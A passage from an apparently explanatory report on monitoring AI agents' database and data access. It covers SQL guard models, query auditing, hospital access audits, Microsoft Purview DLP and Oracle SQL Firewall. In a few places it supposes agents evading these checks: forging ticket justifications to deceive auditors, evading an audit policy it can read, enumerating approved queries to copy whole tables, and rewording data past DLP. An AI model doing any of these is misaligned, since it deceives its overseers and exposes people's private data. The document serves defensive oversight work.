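- The guard is a separate language model. It reads the queries, the database's structure and the rule, reasons step by step and decides whether to allow the request.

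The trained model, by contrast, is the assistant itself. The researchers separately trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on examples containing reasoning about both privacy and the SQL. They then trained each model further to prefer its own correct answers to its incorrect ones.

*SAFENLIDB* reports a score for each type of attack. The percentages imply that ShieldSQL contains 292 harmful and 248 harmless sequences, so we can estimate detection and false positive rates for the whole set. "Reference SQL" in the table means the correct query that the researchers supplied for each question. The last two columns show the overall accuracies that *SAFENLIDB* reports.

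| Method | Harmful caught | Harmless refused | Accuracy, ShieldSQL | Accuracy, SecureSQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Static check, reference SQL | 77% | 40% | 60.2% | 37.1% |
| Static check, SQL by Llama 3 70B | 24% | 24% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Executed-result check, reference SQL | 33% | 13% | 58.2% | 40.8% |
| Executed-result check, SQL by Llama 3 70B | 24% | 8% | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| Guard (Llama 3 8B), reference SQL | 68% | 73% | 47.4% | 61.3% |
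| Guard (Llama 3 70B), reference SQL | 65% | 74% | 46.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 69% | 9% | 79.1% | 60.2% |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | 85% | 16% | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 10% | 81.9% | 63.1% |

The static check's published overall accuracy is 60.2%, but its other scores imply about 69%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. Both guards in the table scored lower on ShieldSQL than the 54% a program would get by refusing every request.

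The static check catches many combinations, but crudely, by refusing any query that mentions a column on its list. It refuses the query for students without a disability because that query mentions the disability column. It also refuses a query that lists disabilities without names, although *SAFENLIDB* counts this as harmless because nobody can connect an entry to a student. It can't catch a disclosure through a column that isn't on its list.

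Its detection rate fell from 77% to 24% when Llama 3 70B wrote the SQL, partly because of how the test works. In a separate measurement, Llama 3 70B's SQL gave the right result for only about a third of ShieldSQL's harmless questions. If the model also wrote the wrong SQL for a harmful question, the query may have revealed nothing, but the test still counted it as a miss. A monitor at the database would read the SQL the agent actually sent, so neither version of the test measures the monitor's performance exactly.

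The executed-result check raises fewer false alarms but misses two-thirds of the harmful sequences, even with the reference SQL. It caught only one of the 30 that used sums and averages. Those queries return ordinary numbers, which reveal the protected fact only when someone combines them. Checking the data a query returns works better than checking its wording when the returned rows are themselves harmful, as in the admissions database, but it doesn't help when the harm is in the difference between two results.

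A guard can in principle reason about such differences. In this test, its main fault was refusing too much. Qwen2.5-7B, used as the guard, caught about 85% of harmful sequences but also refused 90% of harmless ones. The newest language models tested date from the first half of 2025. Current models are much stronger, so a new test would probably give better results for both the guard and the models that worked from a prompt.

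The trained Llama model had the best accuracy on ShieldSQL, but its training data came from the same process as that test set. SecureSQL is a fairer test of performance on unfamiliar data, and the model's lead over the best guard there was only 0.1 percentage points. It caught 45% of SecureSQL's direct requests for protected data, while the untrained version caught 74%. Training made the model refuse far fewer harmless requests, but evidently also made it miss some harmful ones.

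Even if the trained Llama model performed as well in practice as it did on ShieldSQL, it would refuse many harmless sessions. If agents ran 10,000 sessions a day and ten were harmful, the model would catch eight or nine of the ten and refuse nearly 1,600 harmless ones. Only about 0.5% of its refusals would be correct.

The test conversations are also very short. Most methods did worse as the number of questions rose from one to three, though the trained models held up fairly well. The trained Llama model did worst on sequences that included unrelated, harmless questions, where it caught 64%. An agent's log may run to hundreds of statements, most of which normally have nothing to do with a particular disclosure.

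Unlike a database log, the trained model is also not independent of the agent, because the same model writes the SQL and makes the privacy decision. The static and executed-result checks, and a guard that uses a different model, can run at the database without the agent's cooperation.

### What an audit of one session can guarantee

If an agent may request only exact totals from data that doesn't change, an auditor can use the linear test to guarantee that the answers in one session never determine anyone's salary. The available checks for arbitrary SQL offer no such guarantee, and the detection rates in *SAFENLIDB* are too low to rely on.

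Even the guarantee for totals covers only what the agent learned from the audited queries. Agents also read files, e-mails and web pages, and a staff newsletter that mentions one person's bonus could complete a disclosure that the auditor had ruled out. An agent can also carry results from one session to the next by saving them in a shared document. An auditor that starts afresh each session doesn't take those results into account, so it treats the first query as harmless.

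The same thing happens with several agents. Suppose one agent asks for the sales team's total and another asks for the total of the five older members. Neither has learned Priya's salary, and separate audits would correctly pass both. But if the agents report to the same manager or write to the same document, anyone who reads both totals can subtract one from the other to get her salary. In symbols, *eⱼ* is a combination of the queries in histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ taken together, but not of the queries in either history alone. Improving the separate audits can't fix this, because each would need information from the other agent's log.

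The auditor therefore has to combine the histories of all the agents and accounts that might share results. When several agents share a login, their histories are already combined, but this also mixes in unrelated agents and makes it hard to tell who learned what (a later section covers shared logins). It would be better to group agents by who receives their output, although these groups are hard to keep up to date and don't account for employees who compare reports with each other.

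Pooling also means that everyone uses up the same allowance. A company with 10,000 employees could safely release up to 9,999 independent totals. The finance team's agents might use most of these in a week, and the auditor would then refuse reasonable requests from HR. The company could make such refusals less likely by auditing only a few columns, such as salaries and diagnoses, or by publishing a fixed set of statistics that all the agents use.

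A pooled audit can also make refusals leak information again. The proof for simulatable auditors assumes that the asker already has every answer the auditor uses. If the auditor refuses HR's agent because of an answer it gave to finance, HR's agent may learn something about that answer from the refusal. The linear test for totals ignores the answers, so its refusals don't reveal them, but they can still reveal which groups of people another department has asked about.

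## Hospitals that audit who opened which patient record

Hospitals give staff wide access to patients' records and look for misuse afterwards. Thousands of employees may be able to open a record, although only a few of them treat the patient. A grant summary on Grantome, a site that lists research funding, describes the arrangement as free access followed by an audit, with the threat of "dire consequences" for anyone who abuses it. Hospital auditing is the closest long-running parallel to letting an AI agent query most of a company's database and checking the log later.

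*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) explains why hospitals don't simply restrict access. Junior doctors and medical students can change departments as often as once a week, so a list of who may open which record would soon be wrong, and a mistaken refusal could interfere with a patient's care. Companies similarly grant AI agents broad access because they can't predict every table a task will need, although refusing an agent's query seldom endangers anyone.

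In one week, the logs at the University of Michigan Health System recorded 4.5 million accesses by about 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Hospitals commonly examined such logs only after a complaint or to protect celebrities.

### Finding a reason in the data

Fabbri and LeFevre start from the idea that a legitimate access usually has a reason, and that the reason is often somewhere else in the same database. In their example, the log shows that Dr Dave opened Alice's record on 1 January 2010. The program runs a query like this one:

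```
SELECT log.id, appointments.date
FROM log, appointments
WHERE log.patient = appointments.patient
  AND log.employee = appointments.doctor;
```

The query finds that Alice had an appointment with Dave that day, so the program marks the access as explained and can give Alice the reason in a sentence. Fabbri and LeFevre call such a query an explanation template, because one query can explain thousands of accesses. The template has to connect the patient to the particular employee. If Alice had an appointment with somebody else, that alone would be no reason for Dave to read her file. (The simple version above accepts an appointment on any date, and a stricter one would add a condition on the time.)

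Dave also opened the record of Bob, whose appointment was with Dr Mike. A longer template connects Bob to Mike through the appointment, and Mike to Dave through the paediatrics department where both work.

Nurses were harder, because appointments name only the doctor and Michigan gave doctors and nurses different department codes. The program therefore worked out who works together from the log itself. For two employees *u* and *v*, it calculated

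link(*u*, *v*) = Σ 1/*n*²

where the sum covers every patient whose record both of them opened, and *n* is the number of employees who opened that patient's record. A patient whom only these two saw adds 1/4 to the link, while a patient whom 20 people saw adds 1/400. A clustering program then divided the staff into groups with strong links. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care, and it included the medical students who were training there that week.

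With these groups, the templates explained over 94% of accesses. Most accesses were repeats, however, and the program counts a repeat as explained because the same employee had opened the same record before. If an employee snoops once without being noticed, the program will therefore count the next time they open that record as explained. First accesses are a better test, and the share of them that the templates explained depended on how much data the program had and how long a chain of connections it accepted.

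| Reasons accepted for a first access | Share explained |
|---|---:|
| Appointment, visit or document involving the same doctor | 11% |
| The same, plus laboratory, medication and X-ray records | 34% |
| Longer chains, typically through two kinds of record | 51% |
| Chains that also use the inferred groups | 73% |

Even with 94% of accesses explained, the hospital would have had nearly 40,000 unexplained accesses a day. Many came from staff who serve the whole hospital, such as anaesthetists and the nurses who help with intravenous lines. They had good reasons to open the records, but those reasons were missing from the available data.

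Longer chains also explain accesses they shouldn't. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, made by pairing employees with patients at random. In one setting, after they added the laboratory, medication and X-ray records, about a third of the accesses the templates explained were fake.

Random pairs are also much easier to spot than real snooping, because curious employees look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours. If a nurse at the cancer centre opens the file of a neighbour whom a doctor there is treating, the method treats the inferred group as the explanation and nobody reviews the access. The Michigan test contained no confirmed misuse, so it shows how much of the log the method can set aside but not how many snoopers it would find. The work led to a company, Maize Analytics. A slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing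 Insider Accesses* (2017) advertises that the company's product filters out 95–99% of accesses, but that figure doesn't show how many snoopers it would find either.

### Learning from privacy officers

Boxwala and colleagues (2011) tried to rank accesses by how suspicious they were, so that an officer could begin with the most suspicious. They trained two standard models, logistic regression and a support vector machine, to distinguish violations from safe accesses, using examples labelled by hospital security staff. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes the data. Two Boston hospitals supplied 34.1 million accesses from six months of 2009, of which security experts labelled 1,504, with about one violation for every seven safe accesses. Each access had 37 features, such as whether the employee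 and patient shared a surname, whether the patient was a VIP, and whether the patient had visited a clinic within the week.

The labels had a serious flaw. Either all of an employee's labelled accesses were violations or none were, because the officers had found it natural to pick out suspicious employees and label a random sample of each one's accesses. Menon and colleagues had to remove the employees' identities before training their own model, which would otherwise have memorised which employees were trustworthy and appeared to predict violations perfectly.

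A model trained on these labels may learn to recognize suspicious employees, but a hospital also needs to catch the normally careful nurse who looks up one famous patient. Catching isolated violations matters even more with an AI agent, because the same agent may run thousands of proper queries and one harmful one. Violations were also far more common in the sample than they would be in a real log, so a good score on the sample would overstate how many of the top-ranked accesses in a whole log were misuse.

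Labels are scarce because each one takes a lengthy investigation, and officers can generally examine no more than a few hundred cases per review period. This shortage has held back the whole field. Hedda noted in a 2018 Vanderbilt University thesis that many hospitals raised alerts using rules that nobody had tested empirically. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* also describes tests on real audit logs as rare.

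### Which alerts to check

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff accessed patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day in 2017 and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officers could investigate. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied how to choose which alerts to investigate. They used four rules, which raise an alert if the employee and patient share a surname, an address or a department, or live within half a mile of each other. After removing repeat accesses, they got about 420 alerts a day from these rules.

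The researchers treat the problem as a game in which the auditors commit to a policy first and each employee then decides whose record to open, if any. The best policies they found randomly vary the order in which auditors check the types of alert and limit the time spent on each type. Always starting with the most serious type and continuing until the day's time runs out did very badly in their simulations, because an employee who knows the order can choose a record whose alert the auditors will never reach.

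The logic of deterrence is easiest to see for one employee and one record. Suppose the employee gains *G* from reading a neighbour's file without an audit and loses *L* if an auditor checks the access. If auditors check a share *θ* of such alerts, snooping stops being worthwhile when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

*θL* ≥ (1 − *θ*)*G*, or *θ* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same hospital, uses an expert's advice to set *G* at 450 and *L* at 2,500 for a neighbour's record. Auditors would then have to check 15% of these alerts, or about 21 of the 140 that arrive each day. A harsher penalty lowers the share they have to check.

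The numbers for *G* and *L* are educated guesses, and in the 2018 simulations every employee in the sample was also a potential snooper. The simulations are a good argument for unpredictable audits, but they can't show how much snooping those audits would prevent in a hospital.

The 2019 paper adds an on-screen warning that the access may be investigated. In three months of Vanderbilt's logs, users turned back after 18.6% of these warnings. Yan and colleagues treat this as the rate at which warnings deter honest staff, and count it as a drawback. But some of those users may have been snoopers whom the warning deterred, and the log doesn't distinguish them from honest staff.

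Since 2018, Vanderbilt has also required staff to type a justification before they open the record of a celebrity or other public figure. Fabbri and LeFevre had considered asking for a reason at every access but rejected the idea as too much work for staff. A snooper can also invent a reason.

### Do audits change behaviour?

The strongest evidence comes from a trial of warning e-mails at a large academic medical centre. The hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access between January and July 2018, according to MedPath's registry entry, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*. About half of them received an e-mail the night they were flagged. HealthITSecurity's *Employee Email Warnings Reduce EHR Snooping, Unauthorized PHI Access* reports that the e-mail told them they had been identified opening a patient's record with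 no known work-related purpose.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees* reports that between 20 and 70 days later, 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) had snooped again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning (40%).

The trial's lead sponsor was Protenus, which sells patient-privacy monitoring to hospitals. The registry lists the trial as randomised, but the published paper describes it as nonrandomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A gap this large would be hard to explain by such differences alone, though two months is too short to know whether the effect lasts.

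The hospital also logged record access by the employees who were not warned, and four in ten of them repeated the offence. Logging alone evidently did little to deter people who had already snooped once, but it may deter others. A nurse interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture* said she would certainly not lend out her login, because the computer records everything done under it.

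Recent British experience suggests that many hospitals don't follow up their alerts consistently. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health records in England, interviewed staff responsible for protecting those records. The resulting paper, *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), reports that staff don't always have time to check suspicious accesses, even when software flags them. Hospitals often learn of a case only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something, and the scale of the problem is unknown.

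The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, counted over 300 cases of snooping reported by organisations between January and mid-October 2026, excluding reports it had yet to assess (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). The count depends on what hospitals detect and disclose, so a hospital with better monitoring could report more cases than one with more snooping. In June, the ICO's *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026) called inappropriate access rare and mainly a cultural problem. It may well be rare as a share of all accesses, but that is hard to establish if hospitals detect so much of it by chance.

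The ICO has prosecuted only 16 healthcare workers in the past decade, so most of the deterrent has to come from employers. CHFT, an NHS hospital trust, reminded staff in a notice titled *Colleagues should not access patient records unless directly involved in patient care* that other trusts had dismissed or disciplined people over cases in Nottingham and Liverpool. In November the ICO wrote to more than 200 health service leaders and asked them to confirm personally that their monitoring works.

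### A reason that the agent cannot write

Explanation templates could work well for agents that handle one person's case at a time. Suppose a customer-service agent opens the account of customer 4127. The company can look for a support ticket that gave it a reason:

```
SELECT log.id
FROM log, tickets
WHERE log.customer = tickets.customer
  AND log.agent = tickets.assigned_agent
  AND log.time BETWEEN tickets.opened AND tickets.closed
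  AND tickets.created_by <> log.agent;
```

If the agent also opens customer 4128's account and no ticket mentions that customer, the access stays unexplained and somebody can review it. The same check could catch the mix-up described earlier, in which an agent looked for Joyce's medical record and returned Jake's, unless Jake also had an open request.

The last condition in the query is essential because an agent that can open tickets could otherwise create a reason for anything it reads, whether to deceive someone or just to tidy up its work. The company also has to stop the agent from editing existing tickets or changing the name of their creator. An agent could easily type a justification into a box, as Vanderbilt's staff do, but that would be only the model's own account of why it read the data.

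Two of the Michigan templates would fail for this reason. One accepts an access if the same doctor produced a document about the patient. Agents write notes and summaries all the time, so an agent could explain nearly every access by writing one. The other accepts repeat accesses, so after an agent opened a record by mistake, the template would accept every later access to it.

*Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (2025) proposes storing users' requests in one log and decisions to allow or deny access in another, and protecting the second log with cryptographic hashes. An auditor could compare the requests with what the agent opened. The request log would need the same protection, since it contains the reasons for access.

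Hospital applications log the user and the patient for each access. A database log contains SQL, and Fabbri and LeFevre point out that it is much harder to tell from a query whose records it used. For example, `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE balance < 0` doesn't identify any customers. The company could record the customer numbers that each query returns, which would take some extra storage, or make the agent fetch accounts through a tool that accepts one customer at a time.

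Analytical work fits the method poorly. If an agent has to calculate average spending by region, its reason covers every customer in the table, and the template can't tell the report from a theft of the same rows. A real ticket can also be malicious. An attacker who writes to customer support about someone else's account creates exactly the record that the template looks for, so the company still has to verify who sent the request. (Tying each query to a person is the job of the identity controls discussed later.)

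Deterrence transfers poorly from hospital staff to AI agents. If an agent loses nothing from an audit, *L* is zero and the formula gives *θ* ≥ 1, so randomly checking a fraction of its queries provides no deterrent. A warning e-mail would not help either unless someone put its contents into the agent's instructions or training, because a new session normally starts with no memory of the last one. Sanctions can still influence the people who choose an agent's permissions and the companies that sell it.

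Auditing an agent is useful because somebody can then fix the cause of a violation, for example by removing access to a table or correcting an instruction. This is easier than with hospital staff in one respect, because a company can apply the fix to every copy of the agent at once, while a hospital has to warn each nurse separately. Auditors therefore need time to investigate causes as well as count violations.

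Unpredictable audits also matter less when an agent opens the wrong account by mistake, because it isn't trying to avoid the auditors. They can reasonably check the most damaging types of alert first. They would need to vary the order again if an attacker might be directing the agent, or if the agent could read the audit policy and had some reason to evade it.

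## Data-loss-prevention rules applied to Microsoft 365 Copilot and agents

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools check what a message, file or prompt contains. They could complement a database monitor by examining what an agent does with the answer to a query. Microsoft sells DLP as part of Purview, its set of data protection tools, and has extended the rules to AI agents and to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams.

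### How the tools recognise sensitive content

The simplest rules match a pattern, such as that of a payment card number. Many card numbers have 16 digits, the last of which is a check digit calculated from the other 15 with the Luhn formula. To check a number, a program doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds the results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling gives one 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits are 1s, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

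The formula was meant to catch typing errors, and passing it is weak evidence that a number belongs to a card. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes.

Suppose an agent exports a million 16-digit numbers, of which 1,000 are card numbers and the rest are order numbers. A rule that checks only the Luhn checksum flags all the cards but also about 99,900 order numbers, so its precision is 1%. A better rule also requires nearby supporting evidence, such as the words "expiry date". If those words appear beside 95% of the cards and 1% of the order numbers, the rule flags 950 cards and about 1,000 order numbers. Precision rises to 49%, but the rule misses 50 cards.

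A rule can also require several matches in the same file before it raises an alarm. Cisco's *Best Practices for the Data Loss Protection Policy* says that its built-in rules need only one match by default, and recommends a higher threshold to reduce false positives. With a threshold of one, a file with ten random order numbers has a 65% chance of raising an alarm. With a threshold of ten, it has almost no chance, although a file with 100 order numbers would still raise an alarm slightly more than half the time. The higher threshold also lets through a message containing a single real card number, the kind of leak a customer-service agent would be most likely to send.

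Exact matching avoids most of these false alarms by comparing text with a list of the company's real records. The list usually holds hashes, which are codes calculated from each value, so that it doesn't expose the records. If it covers a million cards, a random number that passes the Luhn check has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being on it. Exact matching suits data from a database because the records are already in a table, but the company has to update the list as the table changes.

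Documents have no such table of values, and Security Boulevard's *Classes of Protected Information and DLP* (2011) described fingerprinting as the main method for companies' proprietary text. One common version splits a document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a hash of each. The sentence "The board will close the Leeds factory in March" has five such runs. If someone changes "close" to "shut", only "the Leeds factory in March" still matches.

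A trained classifier learns from examples of sensitive and ordinary documents, so it can recognise a contract that was not among them. With sensitivity labels, a person or an automatic rule marks a file "Confidential", and the DLP tool checks the label rather than the text. This check is simple and exact, provided the file has the right label.

### Few measured error rates

In *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention*, Hart, Manadhata and Johnson (2011) tested trained classifiers on confidential documents that WikiLeaks and other archives had published. The classifiers missed less than 3% of the sensitive documents, and less than 1% of their alarms were false.

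The second figure would be much worse in ordinary use. If half of the test documents were sensitive, the same classifier's precision would be only about 9% in a company where one document in 1,000 is sensitive.

Hart and colleagues tested on real leaked documents. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) therefore unfairly includes their test among the earlier DLP tests it criticises for using artificial "sensitive" documents built from public sources such as articles and tweets. But it is reasonable to doubt that their results would carry over to a company's daily traffic, because documents that someone chose to leak aren't typical of what employees send.

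No independent test from 2025 or 2026 seems to give detection and false positive rates for a current DLP product, including those that check agents. The closest available figure comes from a survey of 300 security leaders by Cyberhaven, which sells DLP software. They reported that, on average, 51% of their DLP alerts were false positives. This figure reflects what managers believe, and it doesn't measure how many leaks the tools missed.

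Counting missed leaks also takes a lot of work, because someone has to read messages that the rules did not flag. If one unflagged message in 10,000 is sensitive, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find ten.

### What Purview checks, and when

Microsoft's documentation for Copilot describes two kinds of check. The first examines the text a user types into a prompt. If the text contains, for example, a card number, Purview can stop Copilot from answering, or let it answer without sending anything to an outside web search. The second examines only the labels on stored files and e-mails. If a rule excludes items labelled "Confidential", Copilot may list such an item as a source but may not use its contents.

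Both checks run before Copilot writes its answer, so neither examines the answer. A card number in an unlabelled spreadsheet could therefore appear in a reply to a harmless question. If the user then e-mailed that reply, an ordinary DLP rule for e-mail could still catch the number.

The Copilot rules have other gaps. Purview doesn't scan files that users upload with a prompt, and the label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or e-mails sent before 2025. The rules cover stored files only if they are in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's file services. A changed rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The ready-made policy for prompts starts in simulation mode, which Microsoft says only logs matches, so an administrator has to change that setting before the policy can block anything.

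Asböck (2026) reports in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that a separate setting now lets administrators keep e-mail from outside the company out of the material Copilot draws on. Such e-mail could contain text written to manipulate the assistant. The setting is off by default.

For agents, the checks apply mainly to their communication with people. Microsoft (2026) says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing them. The table below shows which of these agents' exchanges Purview covers, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365.

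| Exchange | Recorded in the audit log | DLP can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Between an agent and a person, by Teams, e-mail or shared file | Yes | Yes |
| Between an agent and a tool | Yes | No |
| Between two agents | Yes | No |

A database is a tool in this sense. An agent could read a customer table and pass the rows to another agent without any DLP check, and the rules would apply only when one of the agents wrote to a person. The database's own log is still needed for the earlier steps.

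Coverage also depends on the type of agent. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists some agents that support DLP and labels, and others that support only data classification, which identifies sensitive content but doesn't block it. The second group includes the agents in Fabric, Microsoft's data analytics platform, which are among the agents most likely to work directly with a company's tables.

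Administrators can easily leave even a supported agent out of a DLP policy. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that a policy written for users and groups silently excludes agents unless an administrator adds them. An agent outside every policy produces no entries in the DLP reports, so a report may show no violations only because no policy applied to the agent.

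DLP also doesn't notify an agent when it blocks one of the agent's actions. A person who asks Copilot for restricted content gets a message, which Microsoft recently standardised, saying that a company policy limited the answer. If Purview blocks an agent's e-mail, the agent might record it as sent and continue to the next step. Microsoft sends the alerts to the agent's owner, who has to work out how the block affected the rest of the task. These alerts add to a workload that already overwhelms many security teams.

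Hoitingh reports in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) that Microsoft extended Purview DLP in November to Cowork, a form of Copilot that carries out longer tasks. For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft describes a check that blocks sensitive input before the agent starts.

### The confidential e-mails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised e-mails labelled "Confidential" even where a company had a DLP rule to prevent this. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service notice of 3 February, which attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected.

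Customers discovered the fault, and Office365ITPros dates their first reports to 21 January. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* is more cautious, because Microsoft's notices give that date as the start of the problem without making clear whether the fault appeared then or was first reported then. The exposure may therefore have begun earlier.

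Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February and within three hours had found the cause and begun to deploy a fix. On 19 February the fix had still not reached everyone. Microsoft was monitoring the rollout and expected to finish by its next update, scheduled for 24 February.

The original notice drew little attention, saying only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack credits the news site BleepingComputer with the first report, two weeks after the notice, but Office365ITPros had published its article on 13 February. Its author, who writes about Microsoft 365 for a living, had an affected account and learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

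The known harm was limited. Microsoft said that the user had written the e-mails, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, a reprint of a BBC report, reports that the NHS said no patient information had been exposed. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations.

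Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". This can only mean that the rules still existed, since Copilot wasn't following them. A rule that fails this way probably raises no alert either, because the alert depends on the same check that failed.

A company could have found the fault soon after it appeared by planting a "Confidential" message in each mail folder and asking Copilot about it every day. Office365ITPros ran a similar test after the fix, sending a "Confidential" e-mail about an invented Project Bunny and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Office365ITPros reasonably asks why Microsoft's own testing missed a folder as ordinary as Sent Items.

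Another check would be to search Purview's audit log for Copilot answers that used items a rule should have excluded. Microsoft's documentation says the log records the labels of the files an AI tool opens. The documentation doesn't mention e-mail labels, so this search might have missed the fault.

### When an agent rewrites the data

The Copilot fault was a software bug that Microsoft could fix. A more lasting difficulty is that agents seldom pass on data unchanged. They summarise reports, translate e-mails and calculate figures from tables, which is much of what companies use them for.

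Suppose an agent reads the plan to close the Leeds factory and writes to a supplier, "Production in Leeds ends this spring." The message contains none of the document's five-word sequences, so the fingerprint doesn't match, but the supplier has learned the secret. The same is true if the agent translates the plan into German.

Calculation removes even more of what data-loss-prevention rules look for. An agent might read 5,000 customers' balances and report that a third of the customers in one city are behind on their payments. That sentence could be confidential, but it contains no account number that pattern matching could detect and no value from the table for exact matching. Several totals that look harmless separately can also reveal one person's salary when combined, as the section on query auditing showed.

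A trained classifier has the best chance of detecting sensitive content in rewritten text, because it can learn to recognize sensitive subjects without the original wording. But a classifier trained on ten-page contracts may do badly on a one-line summary of one. Hart and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents as people had written them, so their error rates don't apply to an agent's summaries.

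Some facts are sensitive only because of what they imply. For example, Costante and colleagues note that a patient who takes antiretroviral drugs most probably has HIV. A rule that searches for "HIV" would miss a list of prescriptions for these drugs. Costante and colleagues propose a map of such connections, in which each piece of information has a sensitivity score and each link has a probability. A monitor could then treat the prescription as nearly as sensitive as the diagnosis. However, someone has to draw up the map, and it can cover only the inferences that person thought of.

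DLP has never been good at stopping employees from paraphrasing a document, but rewording a customer list takes a person effort and might look odd to a colleague. An agent rewrites nearly everything it handles, so the rewriting gives an investigator no reason for suspicion. A company also cannot simply block everything an agent derives from confidential data, because the payments report may be exactly what the finance director asked for, and a regional total is often safe to share even when the records behind it are not.

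### Labels that follow the data

The usual reply is to stop relying on the wording. If a label stays attached to data wherever the data goes, the tool doesn't have to recognise a summary. It only has to know which sources the agent read. The simplest rule gives each output the strictest label among its sources:

label(output) = max(label(*s*₁), …, label(*sₖ*)),

where *s*₁ to *sₖ* are all the items the agent read before it wrote the output. A German summary of a confidential plan is then confidential, however little it resembles the plan.

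This rule depends on a complete record of what the agent read, which software outside the model can keep. It doesn't judge whether a source influenced the output, so it labels too much. Suppose 1% of a company's files are confidential and an agent reads 50 files picked at random for each task. About 40% of its outputs would be labeled confidential (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), including many that contained nothing secret. If other agents used those outputs, the label would keep spreading. Employees would need a way to lower the label, and each request would take someone's time.

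Microsoft's products did only part of this in mid-2026. Purview's log records which labelled files an agent opened, but according to the Agent 365 documentation, new content from these agents doesn't inherit the labels of its sources. An agent with permission to read a confidential plan can therefore save an unlabelled summary in a shared folder, and Copilot may use that summary in an answer even though its label rule excludes the plan. Microsoft may have narrowed this gap since, as *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) lists labelling among the areas with updates after Microsoft's November conference.

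Query results normally reach the agent as plain text with no label. The Data Flow Control system described earlier applies rules to rows while the database calculates an answer, but it does not control what the agent does with the answer afterwards. A label on a salary column would carry over to an e-mail only if the database, the agent's software and the mail system all passed it on.

Limiting what the agent can read is cruder but more dependable, because an agent can't summarise or translate a file it hasn't opened. Office365ITPros recommends a SharePoint setting that hides whole sites with confidential material from Copilot. Agents in Agent 365 can open only the files that someone has explicitly shared with them.

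## SQL firewalls and agent identities in Oracle and Microsoft databases

Databases can themselves limit what an agent does. Oracle's SQL Firewall restricts which statements an account may run, and its newer Deep Data Security restricts which rows and columns each person may see, even when an agent sends the query. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which connects agents to Microsoft databases, can pass on the identity of the person an agent is working for.

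### One agent's queries in Oracle's SQL Firewall

Oracle explains that an administrator sets up SQL Firewall by having it capture the normal statements of one database account, then reviewing them and generating an approved list. The firewall then compares each new statement from that account with the list and logs or blocks any that don't match. The list also covers the client's network address, operating-system user and program.

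Consider a furniture shop whose customer-service agent has its own database account. During the capture period, the agent often runs statements like this one:

```
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 4127;
```

The firewall replaces the value with a placeholder before it stores the statement, so the entry on the approved list looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = :value
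```

When enforcement begins, the agent connects from its usual server. The firewall checks the connection details once, at login. The agent then looks up customer 5310, and because the structure of the statement matches the entry, the query runs. Next, the customer asks only about late deliveries, and the agent writes a slightly different query:

```
SELECT item, status FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 5310 AND status = 'late';
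```

If no entry has this second condition, the firewall records a violation. In logging mode, the query still runs. In blocking mode, the agent gets the error ORA-47605. This block is a false alarm, but it does little harm because the session stays open, so the agent can run the approved query instead and pick out the late orders itself.

Without placeholders, the list would need an entry for every customer, but placeholders also let the agent run the approved query for customer 1, customer 2 and so on until it has copied the whole table, without causing a violation. Similarly, if the list includes `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE last_used < :value`, which normally clears out old sessions, the agent can empty the table by running the same statement with a future date.

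The firewall is better at stopping new kinds of statement, like the DROP TABLE commands in the Supabase case. It also avoids a weakness of proxies. Oracle points out that because the firewall runs inside the database, it inspects local and encrypted connections, as well as SQL that a stored procedure builds at run time.

The quality of the list depends on what runs during the capture period. The firewall captures only statements that succeed, which keeps an agent's failed guesses off the list. But a harmful statement that succeeds during that period also goes on the list unless the administrator notices it.

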